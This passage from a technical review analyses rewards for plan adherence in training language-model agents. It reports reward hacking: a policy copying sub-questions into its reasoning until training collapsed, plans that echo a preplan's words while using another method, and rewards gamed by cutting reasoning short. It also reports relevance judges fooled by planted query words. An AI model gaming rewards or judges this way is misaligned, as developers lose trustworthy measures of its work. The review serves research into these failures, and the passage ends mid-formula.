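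They also had eight of the models pass the structure to an external tool that calculated the decision. In most configurations, the gap fell below three points. The original gap arose partly because models struggled to apply the rule, for instance when adding up a rubric, and partly because some bypassed the structure. The tool removes both problems because the decision has to come from the structure. This remedy is not available for preplans, since no fixed rule turns a strategy into a plan.

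Somov and colleagues also trained two of the models with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one of two responses. The preferred response followed the edited structure, and the rejected one kept the old decision. On the rubric task, this training raised F_Strong for Qwen3-8B from 52% to 73%. On AVeriTeC, it raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and F_ID from 72% to 93%, but F_Strong went from 31% to 29%. The model became more accurate and more consistent with its own checklist, but it did not follow edits to the checklist any more often, and an adherence judge would have recorded only the improvement.

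### Text edits and changes inside the model

All of these tests change text that the model can read. A model might react to an inserted sentence because it is there, even if the model's own sentence would have had little influence in the same place. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares text edits with changes to the model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes for each token at each layer.

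Their tasks were chains of invented facts such as "The r of X is Y". To answer a question, the model had to look up two to six facts in sequence and state each intermediate result. For each step, the researchers prepared a version in which one fact was different, which led to a different and known final answer. They then intervened in two ways:

- In the text edit, they replaced the result in the stated step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.
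- In the internal intervention, called activation patching, they ran the model on the altered facts and recorded its activations where it stated the changed step. They copied these into the original run at the same step and left the text alone.

With Qwen3-4B, the text edit produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. Activation patching at the eighth of the model's 36 layers produced it in 76.9% of 851 cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched a random position. On the cases that both methods covered, 111 answers changed only after the text edit and 14 only after patching. The difference between the two methods was largest on the easiest questions, at 20.2 points for those that needed two lookups, and fell to 6.6 points for those that needed six.

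The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps. Patching changed 54.8% of its answers as predicted, and the rate fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating results from text edits as upper bounds. This seems sensible, but some of the difference between the text-edit and patching estimates may reflect limits of patching. When they patched the original fact in the prompt, which the answer has to depend on, only 83% of answers changed as predicted. The true rate for stated steps could therefore lie between the two estimates. PPC's intervention is also a text edit, and a cruder one, because a mismatched preplan has no predicted answer to check the result against.

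### Training for dependence directly

If dependence is what developers want, they could try to reward it without asking a judge about adherence. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT* (Likelihood-Based Intervention Faithfulness Training), measure how much less likely a model's original answer becomes after a change to one reasoning step. For question q, reasoning r and answer a, the score of step i is

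$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning after the change. A score of 0 means that the change had no effect on the answer's probability. A score of 3 means that the answer became about 20 times less likely, since e³ ≈ 20.

To produce r⁽ⁱ⁾, a program replaces the step with an irrelevant fact from a collection of about 350,000 facts and equations. The model rewrites the fact in the style of the original step, then regenerates the rest of the reasoning. LIFT keeps the altered traces that score between 0.5 and 8 and fine-tunes the model on what came after the inserted fact, giving more weight to traces with higher scores. It also trains on correct answers to keep accuracy from collapsing.

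In the table, the first number in each pair is for a baseline fine-tuned on final answers only, and the second is for LIFT. The dependence score is the average of the step scores.

| Model | Dependence on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K | Dependence on StrategyQA | Accuracy on StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
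| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

Dependence rose in every case, and also on two related measures that LIFT does not train for. Swaroop and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable to the baseline. That is fair for most of these results but not for Mistral-7B, which lost nine points on GSM8K. When they removed the training on correct answers, Qwen3-8B's dependence score on GSM8K reached 3.14 and its accuracy fell to 39%.

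How LIFT selects its training data may explain part of this trade-off. LIFT discards traces that score below 0.5, which are typically those in which the model ignored the irrelevant fact or corrected itself. The model then learns from the remaining examples to continue from a bad step. The equivalent for a preplan would be a policy that follows poor advice instead of ignoring it.

LIFT also takes far more compute than a judge. It regenerates and rescores the reasoning for every step, which took about 24 hours for 1,000 questions with each of the two larger models, or almost 90 seconds per question. Fine-tuning then took about ten minutes. If developers computed such scores during GRPO, eight rollouts with five steps each would require 40 regenerations per question, compared with eight judge calls.

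A version for preplans that needs less compute could skip the regeneration. It would compare the log-probability of the policy's existing plan after the original preplan with its log-probability after a different one, which requires only two scoring passes per rollout. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen et al., 2026) uses a similar shortcut as a GRPO reward. It shuffles the lines of a correct solution's reasoning and uses a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how much less likely the answer becomes, averaged over two shuffles. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way reached 46.8% accuracy on five unfamiliar logic and game tasks, compared with 41.8% for a reward based on correct answers.

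Shuffling preplans would probably be a poor test of whether a model uses them, because a preplan is mostly a set of separate observations, while the steps of a derivation build on one another. In PPC's test, shuffling the preplans made little difference to the Qwen models. Wang and Zhang treat this insensitivity to order as evidence that a model uses the content of its preplan, whereas Yu and colleagues treat sensitivity to order as evidence that a model uses its reasoning. Both interpretations can be right because they apply to different kinds of text.

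Policies can also game dependence rewards. Yu and colleagues tried two rewards that delete part of the reasoning and measure the effect on the answer. Average reasoning length fell to 350 and 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the ordinary reward, and the remaining text contained less useful information. Their own reward kept the length at 1,762 tokens, but it made the model more likely to follow misleading hints and less likely to decline unanswerable questions.

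A dependence reward may also have no effect on dependence. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two training runs in which a policy learned when to intervene, one with a bonus for depending on its reasoning and one without. Both runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same settings. The paper reports that measured dependence after training with the bonus (0.080) remained comparable to the base model's (0.126).

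### An experiment that would isolate the adherence reward

The easiest first step would be to run PPC's existing test on the ablation models. If a policy trained without the adherence reward also collapses under a mismatched preplan, the collapse is not evidence for the reward.

A proper experiment would start from one fine-tuned checkpoint and continue training in three ways: with the adherence reward, without it, and with real adherence scores shuffled among the rollouts in each group. Everything else would stay the same, and each version would need several training runs. The researchers would also test the fine-tuned checkpoint to find out how much the plan depended on the preplan before reinforcement learning.

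Every version would then receive the same questions and the same preplans. The questions should have at least two workable methods, A and B, with one preplan recommending each. For the equation above, these could be factoring and the discriminant. A grader who cannot see the preplan would record which method each plan uses. Dependence is then

$$D = P(\text{plan uses B} \mid \text{preplan recommends B}) - P(\text{plan uses B} \mid \text{preplan recommends A})$$

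and the effect of the adherence reward is D for the policy trained with it minus D for the policy trained without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first policy uses the discriminant 70% of the time when its preplan recommends it and 10% of the time otherwise, so D is 0.60. If the other policy's rates are 65% and 10%, its D is 0.55, and the reward has added only 0.05.

Other preplans would serve as controls. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, point out that removing a plan from a model's context also shortens the text and shifts everything after the plan. They recommend controls such as filler of the same length and paraphrases. A paraphrased preplan should not change the choice of method, so any changes it causes give an estimate of the noise.

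Their results also suggest measuring the plan and the execution separately. While Llama-3.1-70B carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation, they compared its internal states with and without an earlier exchange about its plan. The difference shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first action after the plan and the second. A preplan could similarly influence the plan but affect the later steps of the solution much less.

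The analysis should include questions that the policy gets wrong. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic tasks and then changed one intermediate value in each. The model gave the correct new answer in 50.7% of all cases, but in 58.1% of those where its original answer was right. If the adherence reward changes accuracy, keeping only correct answers would make the comparison unfair because each policy would be judged on a different set of questions.

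The researchers should also record the judge's adherence scores for each policy's own preplans and plans. If training with the reward raises both these scores and D, the reward has made plans depend more on their preplans. If it raises the scores but not D, the policy has learned to write preplans and plans that match, without giving the preplan more influence over the choice of method.

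## When shared words are rewarded as a shared strategy

A policy can earn an adherence reward by repeating the words of its own plan, even if the plan does not guide its work. The clearest recorded case is PL-Search, a training method introduced in *Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It trains search agents, which are language models that answer questions by querying a search engine. The agent first writes a plan, a numbered list of sub-questions. For each sub-question, it then writes a short block of reasoning, sends a query, receives three documents and summarizes what it has learned.

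The plan is meant to keep each query focused. In one example, the question is which club the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or, a football award, played for in 2012. An agent without a plan put both parts of the question into one query, retrieved pages about later awards and answered "Lionel Messi". The PL-Search agent first found the 2007 winner, Kaká, then searched for his club in 2012 and answered "Real Madrid".

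### How PL-Search counts shared words

PL-Search does not use a language-model judge. A program measures how many words each block of reasoning shares with its sub-question, using a score called token F1. For a sub-question p and a block of reasoning t,

$$F_1(p, t) = \frac{2\,|p \cap t|}{|p| + |t|}$$

where |p| and |t| are the numbers of tokens in the two texts and |p ∩ t| is the number they share. The score is 1 if both texts contain exactly the same tokens and 0 if they have none in common. Word order makes no difference. The program averages the score over the K steps of the plan to get an alignment score, S, and converts it into a plan reward:

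$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_1(p_k, t_k) \qquad R_{\text{plan}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S > 0.25 \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Qian and colleagues describe 0.25 as the boundary between meaningful alignment and accidental overlap. The full reward is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{ans}} = 0]\,(0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{plan}})$$

The answer score is the token F1 between the agent's answer and the correct one, and the format term checks that the output has the required sections. The bracket equals 1 only if the answer score is zero, so the plan reward has no effect on a rollout whose answer is at least partly right.

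This rule avoids a problem in PPC, where the adherence term can determine the whole update when every rollout in a group is correct. However, it creates an odd edge case where a completely wrong answer can earn 0.2 for its format and plan, while a ten-word answer that contains one word of a two-word reference answer earns only 2/12, or about 0.17.

### Why training collapsed without the threshold

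Qian and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the raw alignment score as its plan reward. Training collapsed around step 90, as the model copied the sub-questions word for word into its reasoning. The average training score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Format and plan rewards alone can contribute up to 0.2, so the model must have been answering few questions correctly by then.

GRPO's normalization probably explains how the reward could do so much damage despite having a weight of 0.1 and applying only to failed answers. PL-Search uses groups of five rollouts. Suppose all five give wrong answers in the correct format, four with an alignment score of 0.28 and one with a score of 0.30. Without the threshold, the rollout that scored 0.30 gets an advantage of 2, the largest possible in a group of five.

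The damage could also compound. A block that only repeats the sub-question contains no reasoning about it, so copying probably led to more wrong answers. More groups would then contain only failures, and the plan reward would determine the update in each.

With the threshold, all five rollouts in the example receive the full plan reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy gains nothing by copying more closely. Training with the threshold remained stable.

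### What the threshold still pays for

The threshold removes the incentive to copy more and more of the plan, but it does not penalize copying. The table shows the plan reward for several ways of responding to a 10-word sub-question. These values hold if each word is one token and every step of the plan looks the same.

| Block of reasoning | Words in the block | Words shared | Token F1 | Plan reward |
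|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the sub-question | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Sub-question repeated once, with 50 other words | 60 | 10 | 20/70 = 0.29 | 1 |
| Sub-question repeated once in a long, careful analysis | 150 | 10 | 20/160 = 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Faithful paraphrase | 30 | 3 | 6/40 = 0.15 | 0.15 |

The careful analysis gets an eighth of the reward that the exact copy gets. Any block that contains the whole sub-question gets the full reward if it is less than seven times the sub-question's length. The reward therefore favors short blocks that restate the question, whatever their other words are.

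Qian and colleagues present a successful output that shows this style of reasoning. The question is who designed the ship used by the leader of the first team to cross Greenland's interior. In the first step, the reasoning is the sub-question with "First, I need to" in front of it. In the second, the reasoning repeats the sub-question about the name of the ship "used by this team leader", but with "Fridtjof Nansen" in place of "this team leader". In the third, it replaces "this ship" with "the Fram". Counting words by hand gives token F1 scores of about 0.89, 0.64 and 0.60. Their average is 0.71, nearly three times the threshold.

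In the last two steps, the agent's most useful action is inserting the names it has just found, and each substitution lowers the score. This is harmless here because the average stays far above the threshold of 0.25. But the example also shows that a high alignment score can come almost entirely from repetition.

### The plan reward still helped

Qian and colleagues measured accuracy on four benchmarks of multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. Removing the plan reward lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points for the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 2.5 points for the instruction-tuned version. Both versions were more accurate with the plan reward on every benchmark. The gains were largest on Bamboogle, a small benchmark with noisier results, but excluding Bamboogle still leaves average gains of about 1.4 and 1.9 points.

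They also tried higher thresholds on the base model. The last column gives the maximum length of a block that restates a 10-word sub-question once and still earns the full reward.

| Plan reward | Multi-hop accuracy | Longest block with full reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | – |
| Threshold of 0.25 | 37.0% | 69 words |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 36.5% | 29 words |
| Threshold of 0.75 | 35.2% | 16 words |

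At 0.75, a block has to be nearly a copy to get the full reward, and accuracy is about the same as with no plan reward. Each setting has only one result, so differences of a point or two may partly reflect chance. Still, the pattern suggests that some overlap helps but demanding more does not.

The shared words may be useful in this task, because an agent that restates a sub-question just before it writes a query is less likely to search for something else. A preplan in PPC instead recommends a method, so a plan that repeats the method's name but does something else gets none of the benefit.

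### Entailment tests that separate words from meaning

A language-model judge can, in principle, recognize when two texts describe the same method in different words, but whether it does so reliably has to be tested. Researchers have studied versions of this question for years in textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge advised the scientist" does not imply "The scientist advised the judge", although the two sentences contain the same words and so have a token F1 of 1.

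McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models had learned shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they built a set of sentence pairs called HANS to test for these shortcuts. BERT, then a leading language model, and other models did very poorly on HANS after training on MNLI, a standard collection of entailment examples.

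*UNMASK* (2026) reports that the smaller version of BERT, after ordinary training, classified 84.6% of MNLI examples correctly. It classified only 9.5% correctly on the HANS pairs that share words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. A method that searches for such shortcuts and corrects for them during training raised its accuracy on these pairs to 54.3%, but results varied widely among the three training runs.

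Larger and newer models also make this mistake. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models trained on a small part of MNLI recognized only 39.2% and 45.1% of the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, compared with 50% for random guessing. Adding general principles about the task as a training signal raised the figures to 47.5% and 50.3%.

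Replacing the words with a representation of their meaning does not necessarily help. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that models trained on graphs of who did what to whom favored "entailment" even more than models trained on text. The paper suggests that the graph-trained models may have learned a new shortcut, based on how many elements two graphs share.

All of these models learned entailment from labeled examples, and they probably learned the shortcut from them too, since shared words usually go with entailment in ordinary data. A prompted judge has had no such training on plan adherence. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to this case because it tested a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, using sentences containing metaphors. The model tended to do worse on pairs with less word overlap, but those pairs also tended to have longer sentences, so overlap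 may not be the cause.

### Relevance judges and planted words

The most direct evidence about prompted judges comes from search engines, where language models now often replace people in rating a passage's relevance to a query. Like a plan-adherence judge, a relevance judge compares two texts and returns a score. Researchers can also add query words to a passage without making it more relevant.

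Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, had nine models available in 2024 rate passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Some passages were 100 random English words with the query inserted somewhere in the middle, so the correct rating was always 0. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. It was fooled less often when the query's words were scattered through the passage.

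Two other prompts reduced this error. One asked for an explanation before the rating, and the other asked the model to consider the purpose of the search and separately rate how well the passage matched that purpose. The simplest prompt asked only for a number, as PPC's does, although PPC's scale describes its levels in more detail.

Alaofi and colleagues also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and human judges had rated irrelevant. All the models generally made larger errors on these than on the nonsense, although GPT-4 usually gave them a 1 rather than a 3. This result is more relevant to plan adherence, because a policy's plans are coherent text about the right problem.

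Inserting a sentence that claimed the passage contained the exact answer was less effective. Nearly all the larger models gave a 0 to every nonsense passage with this sentence. If adherence judges behave similarly, stating that a plan follows the preplan would raise its score less than reusing the preplan's words.

GPT-4o resisted the planted queries well, especially in nonsense passages. But the ordinary passages it wrongly rated relevant contained an average of 81% of the query's words, compared with 71% for those it correctly rated irrelevant. This is only a correlation, and passages with more query words may be harder to judge for other reasons. Still, a judge that rejects obvious nonsense may favor passages that share the query's words when the text is realistic.

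A judge can agree well with people overall and still be misled by shared words. Most of the more capable models agreed with human judges about as well as human judges agree with one another. Alaofi and colleagues found that the simplest prompt also agreed well with people but was much more vulnerable to planted words. In ordinary test data, shared words usually accompany real relevance, so a judge that relies on them can score well.

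### A test that varies words and meaning separately

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, ran the experiment closest to the question of plan adherence. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They took passages that both people and the model had rated irrelevant, and added one sentence at the beginning. For the query "do goldfish grow", the added sentence was one of the following:

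- an answer without the query's words, which said that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives
- the query's words without an answer, in a sentence that presented "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping
- the query itself

When the passage contained the real answer, most models rated it 1 or 2 and rarely 3. Yu, Li and colleagues see this as a failure to recognize meaning without familiar words. That is only partly convincing, because the rest of the passage was still irrelevant. Alaofi and colleagues used a scale with the same four levels, where a 2 means the answer may be unclear or hidden among other material, so a 2 would be reasonable here.

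The results for the query's words are harder to justify. Gemma-3-4B rated the meaningless sentence about word grouping about as highly as the real answer. When the sentence was the query itself, it rated most of the irrelevant passages perfectly relevant. Qwen-3-8B mostly kept its rating at 0 for the word-grouping sentence, and Qwen-3-8B and Mistral-7B were both fairly robust to the bare query.

The models also assigned high probabilities to their incorrect ratings. On one of the two datasets, Gemma assigned an average probability of 0.987 to its correct "relevant" ratings and 0.989 to its incorrect ones, so a developer could not filter out such errors by discarding low-confidence ratings.

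Other recent results also vary by model. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random guessing on irrelevant documents, while more capable models rated fewer documents relevant. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the English query raised the false-positive rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B.

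These tests show that the bias is real but depends heavily on the model and the prompt. They used models released between 2023 and 2025, so they provide little evidence about how the strongest judges of late 2026 would do. But training requires at least one judge call per rollout, which gives developers a reason to choose a smaller, cheaper judge. It is unclear where PPC's unnamed judge falls in this range.

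### Where language-model judges do better

Some evidence favors language-model judges over simpler measures. *RFCLLM* (Chen, Goldwasser and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested how well models understand network protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. It compared each model's answer with the correct one using cosine similarity, which converts both texts into lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. It also used a language model to decide whether the two answers meant the same thing.

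The similarity measure treated "Connected" and "Disconnected" as equivalent, while the language-model judge did not. The measure also failed to match "Request token from AS" with a longer description of a client asking an authorization server for a token, which the judge correctly accepted. Because of such errors, the measure accepted more of GPT-5.2's answers than the judge did when the answers were short names of states (63% versus 52%), and fewer when they were longer descriptions of conditions (29% versus 42%).

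The three researchers also labeled 50 randomly chosen cases themselves and found 98% agreement with the language-model judgments. This is a small sample, and few of the cases may have involved misleading words. The task was also easier than judging adherence, because the judge only had to decide whether a short answer was equivalent to the correct one. A plan can follow a preplan to different degrees, and there is no reference plan to compare it with.

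*LIFT: Scoped Constraints for Evaluating and Training Instruction Following* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an existing reward that checks only words and formatting, such as whether a response contains a required keyword. (The paper is unrelated to the LIFT method that trains for dependence.) By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum, but the median response had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. Some responses contained little more than the required words.

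Goldstein and colleagues then trained the same model on their own tasks, where most of the reward depends on whether a language-model judge finds the requested content in each section of a document, and did not see the same collapse. The two sets of tasks differ in other ways, but a version with prompts closer to those of the original reward also trained normally.

Their judge was far from perfect, with an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels. F1 combines the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. The judge was still good enough to prevent the crudest form of reward hacking. A plan that mentions factoring but uses the discriminant is a subtler case, because it is a complete and sensible plan with the wrong method.

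### Three plans for the same preplan

The equation 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0 can show what a good judge would have to do. Consider this shortened preplan: "Try factoring the left side. Each factor gives a whole line of solutions, so avoid counting shared points twice." Three possible plans are:

- **Factoring in name only:** "Following the factoring strategy for the left side, compute the discriminant in x, then test each value of y and count the solutions."
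- **Factoring without the word:** "Rewrite the expression as a product of two brackets, set either bracket to zero, list the integer pairs in both cases, and subtract one for the origin."
- **General advice:** "Study the structure of the equation, choose a suitable method, and check the solutions."

The table gives each plan's token F1 with the preplan, its reward under PL-Search's threshold, and the score it deserves on PPC's 1-to-5 scale.

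| Plan | Words shared | Token F1 | Reward with a 0.25 threshold | Deserved score on PPC's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring in name only | 7 | 14/42 = 0.33 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Factoring without the word | 3 | 6/46 = 0.13 | 0.13 | 5 |
| General advice | 4 | 8/33 = 0.24 | 0.24 | 2 |

Counting shared words ranks the plans almost exactly backwards. The only plan that follows the preplan gets the lowest reward, below a plan that would suit almost any equation. Ignoring common words such as "the" and "of" would make this worse, because the plan that factors would then share no words with the preplan.

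A language-model judge can do better because it can recognize that a product of two brackets is a factored expression, and that subtracting one for the origin accounts for the shared point. The general advice also fits PPC's description of a score of 2, since a different preplan would hardly have changed the advice.

However, the prompt's cue about named tools could mislead the judge. A judge that takes the cue literally might look for the word "factoring" and find it only in the plan that uses the discriminant.

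A one-level scoring error could teach the policy the wrong habit. Suppose that all eight rollouts in a group are correct and otherwise earn equal rewards. Four have plans that mention factoring but use the discriminant, and the other four have plans that factor without using the word. If the judge gives the first four a 4 and the others a 3, their advantages are +1 and −1, and training makes the discriminant plans more likely. Accurate scores would produce advantages of the same size with the signs reversed.

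No known published study tests PPC's own judge on plans like these. The relevance experiments show that some models would probably fail such a test, and the protocol study suggests that others might do well.

Such a test would be easy to run. For each preplan, a researcher could write four plans, using either the recommended method or a different one, and describing each method once in the preplan's vocabulary and once in other words. All four should be correct and of similar length, so quality and length do not affect the comparison. A reliable judge's score should change a lot when the method changes and hardly at all when only the words do. The most informative comparison is between a plan that uses the recommended method in new words and one that uses a different method in the preplan's words, because a policy that learns to exploit shared vocabulary would write the second kind.

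## PilotRL: judging each action against a plan the model did not write

In PPC and PL-Search, the policy writes both of the texts that the reward compares, so it can raise its score by changing either one. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters on text-based tasks, such as handling objects in a simulated house, crafting items from recipes and solving Wordle puzzles. At first, a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, writes the plan and the policy only has to act on it, so the policy can't raise its score by changing the plan.

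One example in PilotRL comes from BabyAI, a grid world where the agent must reach a red ball four steps ahead and three to the right. The plan is to turn right, move forward three times, turn left and go to the ball. An agent that chose each action without a plan lost track of the ball once it was out of view and needed more than twice as many actions.

The planner revises the plan after every action. It keeps completed steps as written and can change later ones in response to what the agent has observed.

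### The compliance scale and the three stages

DeepSeek-V3 also judges adherence. It receives the task, the plan, the number of the current step and the agent's action, and returns a score with a reason:

- **2** if the action fully follows the plan
- **1** if it partly follows the plan, for instance by using one of several tools that the plan suggested
- **0** if it departs from the plan, or if the output is garbled, badly formatted or irrelevant

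At the second step of the red-ball plan, "move forward" should score 2 and "turn left" should score 0. The agent picks its actions from a short list, so it has less room than a PPC policy to repeat the plan's wording instead of following the plan. But it can write a thought before acting, and the thoughts in the example include phrases such as "According to Step 2 of the global plan". If the judge sees these thoughts, they could influence its score in borderline cases.

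The policy trains with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per task. Stage 1 lasts one epoch and rewards format, adherence and task performance. Stage 2 lasts two epochs. The policy now writes its own plans, and a plan-quality score replaces the adherence score. Stage 3 lasts one epoch and keeps only format and task performance. Lu and colleagues add up normalized components in each stage. If normalizing means dividing each component by its maximum, the rewards are

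$$R_1 = R_{\text{format}} + \frac{R_{\text{adherence}}}{2} + \frac{R_{\text{task}}}{2}$$

$$R_2 = R_{\text{format}} + \frac{R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{execute}} + R_{\text{standard}}}{15} + \frac{R_{\text{task}}}{2}$$

$$R_3 = R_{\text{format}} + \frac{R_{\text{task}}}{2}$$

The format term is 0 or 1. The task term is 2 for an efficient success, 1 for a success with detours and 0 for a failure. Plan quality has three scores, each from 1 to 5, for whether the plan accomplishes the task, whether the agent can carry it out, and whether its format is consistent.

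Under this reading, in stage 1 adherence counts as much as success. An agent that follows the plan perfectly but fails earns 2 in total, the same as one that ignores the plan and succeeds efficiently. An agent that ignores the plan and succeeds with detours earns only 1.5. In PPC, by contrast, the adherence term can never make a well-formed wrong answer score higher than a right one. The heavier weight makes sense when the aim is to teach an agent to follow a stronger model's plans. But the adherence judge does not receive the agent's observations directly, so it may have trouble distinguishing a sensible departure from the plan from a mistake.

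Stage 1 comes first because an agent's success is little evidence of its plan's quality if the agent ignores the plan. Stage 1 is meant to make success depend on the plan, so that stage 2 can improve the agent's plans. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) uses the same order but has a separate planner and executor, and freezes one while it trains the other. In PilotRL, one model plays both roles, so training it to plan can also change how it acts.

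### What an outside plan prevents

In stage 1 of PilotRL, the policy does not write the plan, so it cannot make adherence easier by keeping the plan vague, as a PPC policy can. It can raise its score only by changing its actions or misleading the judge.

When another model writes the plan, a matching action is also better evidence that the policy relied on the plan. A policy that ignored it would score well only when its choice happened to agree with DeepSeek-V3's.

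The policy still has some indirect influence on the plan, because the planner takes the policy's past actions into account. If the agent moves forward when the plan is to turn right, it may get a 0 for that action, but the next version of the plan starts from its new position. An agent can therefore take its own route and lose adherence points only for the actions that depart from the current plan.

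### Does stage 2 make vague plans worthwhile again?

The policy could raise its "executability" score by writing a vague plan, because it now writes the plan and the score depends partly on whether its actions match. The judge is prompted to assess whether the plan is clear and its steps are reasonable, based on how well the agent adhered to it. A plan such as "explore the room, then approach the target" would fit almost any sequence of actions.

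Several parts of the reward discourage this. The prompt also calls for clarity, a vague plan may lose points for correctness, and a plan without guidance may lead to more failures. Under the formula above, raising executability from 1 to 5 adds about 0.27, while turning a failure into an efficient success adds 1. But if all 16 rollouts succeed equally well, GRPO's normalization can magnify small differences in plan quality, as it does with adherence in PPC.

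A plan that predicts what the agent would do anyway seems a more likely shortcut than a vague one. Such a plan can be clear, correct and easy to follow without influencing the agent's actions. Frequent revision makes this shortcut easier, since the policy can rewrite the next step just before it acts. Completed steps stay fixed, so the policy can't change the plan afterward to match its actions, but it can still write down the action it was already about to take.

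Lu and colleagues kept recording the adherence score after they stopped rewarding it. For LLaMA3.1-8B, the score rose markedly in stage 1, then stayed stable with slight growth. This could mean that the policy kept following plans as it had been trained to, or that it learned to write plans that matched how it already tended to act. Testing the later checkpoints on a fixed set of DeepSeek-V3's plans would help distinguish these explanations.

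*A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that is harder to earn with an empty plan. Two frozen agents, one more skilled than the other, attempt each task with and without the plan. The plan earns a reward for each agent that gets further with it, and the reward is larger if the agent also needs fewer steps. A plan that changes nothing can therefore earn a reward only through lucky variation between runs. On unseen tasks in ALFWorld, a household environment, these plans raised the completion rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 28.4% to 55.2%. The drawbacks are that the additional runs take more compute and that a plan earns no reward for an agent that already completes the task without help.

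### Results and ablations

PilotRL trains on four kinds of tasks and tests on those plus two new ones, BabyAI and a maze game. With this training, LLaMA3.1-8B averaged 70.43, compared with 63.33 for reinforcement learning without plans and 67.98 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had neither a plan nor training on these tasks, but it still did better on two of the six benchmarks.

These scores are grades from 0 to 100 that DeepSeek-V3 assigns for success and efficiency. An agent that always succeeds but takes detours could average 75, and so could one that mixes perfect runs with failures.

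Much of PilotRL's lead over plain reinforcement learning may come from simply having a plan. Prompting the untrained LLaMA model to write and update plans, rather than reason one step at a time, raised its score from 41.68 to 47.34. That 5.66-point gain is about 80% as large as PilotRL's 7.10-point lead, although the two may have different causes.

The ablations remove or rearrange whole stages.

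| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PilotRL | 68.53 | 70.43 | 69.77 | 69.58 |
| Without stage 1 | 64.98 | 66.63 | 68.36 | 66.66 |
| Without stage 2 | 65.62 | 66.19 | 67.89 | 66.57 |
| Without stage 3 | 66.04 | 67.94 | 69.44 | 67.81 |
| Stage 2 before stage 1 | 67.22 | 69.36 | 68.87 | 68.48 |
| All rewards at once | 65.80 | 67.21 | 68.79 | 67.27 |
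| Plain reinforcement learning | 63.59 | 63.33 | 67.00 | 64.64 |

Removing stage 1 lowers the average by 2.9 points, but this drop does not isolate the effect of the adherence reward. Removing the stage also removes practice with DeepSeek-V3's plans and moves the spare epoch to stage 3. Practice with good plans could teach the policy to follow them even without an adherence reward, because following them would often lead to success. PilotRL does not test a version of stage 1 that keeps DeepSeek-V3's plans and drops only the adherence reward, which would separate the two effects.

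The version with all rewards at once doesn't isolate it either. In that version, the policy writes its own plans from the start, so it can earn more adherence reward by making them easy to follow. Lu and colleagues attribute the version's lower score to conflicts between the rewards, but easy plans could also have contributed. The order of the stages seems to matter less, since swapping the first two lowered the score by only 1.1 points.

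### One model as planner, environment and grader

DeepSeek-V3 writes the first plans, scores the policy during training and grades the final benchmark. It also simulates the environment by generating what the agent would observe after each action and judging whether the agent has reached its goal, with a transcript of a successful attempt as a guide. Lu and colleagues chose to simulate the environment this way partly because it takes less computation than running the original simulators.

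Whether a shared judge distorts a comparison depends on the type of error. Suppose a model's grade is q + c + h, where q is the true quality of its work, c is the judge's general leniency, and h is any undeserved credit for habits that the model learned from this judge. The difference between two models' grades is then

$$(q_1 - q_2) + (h_1 - h_2)$$

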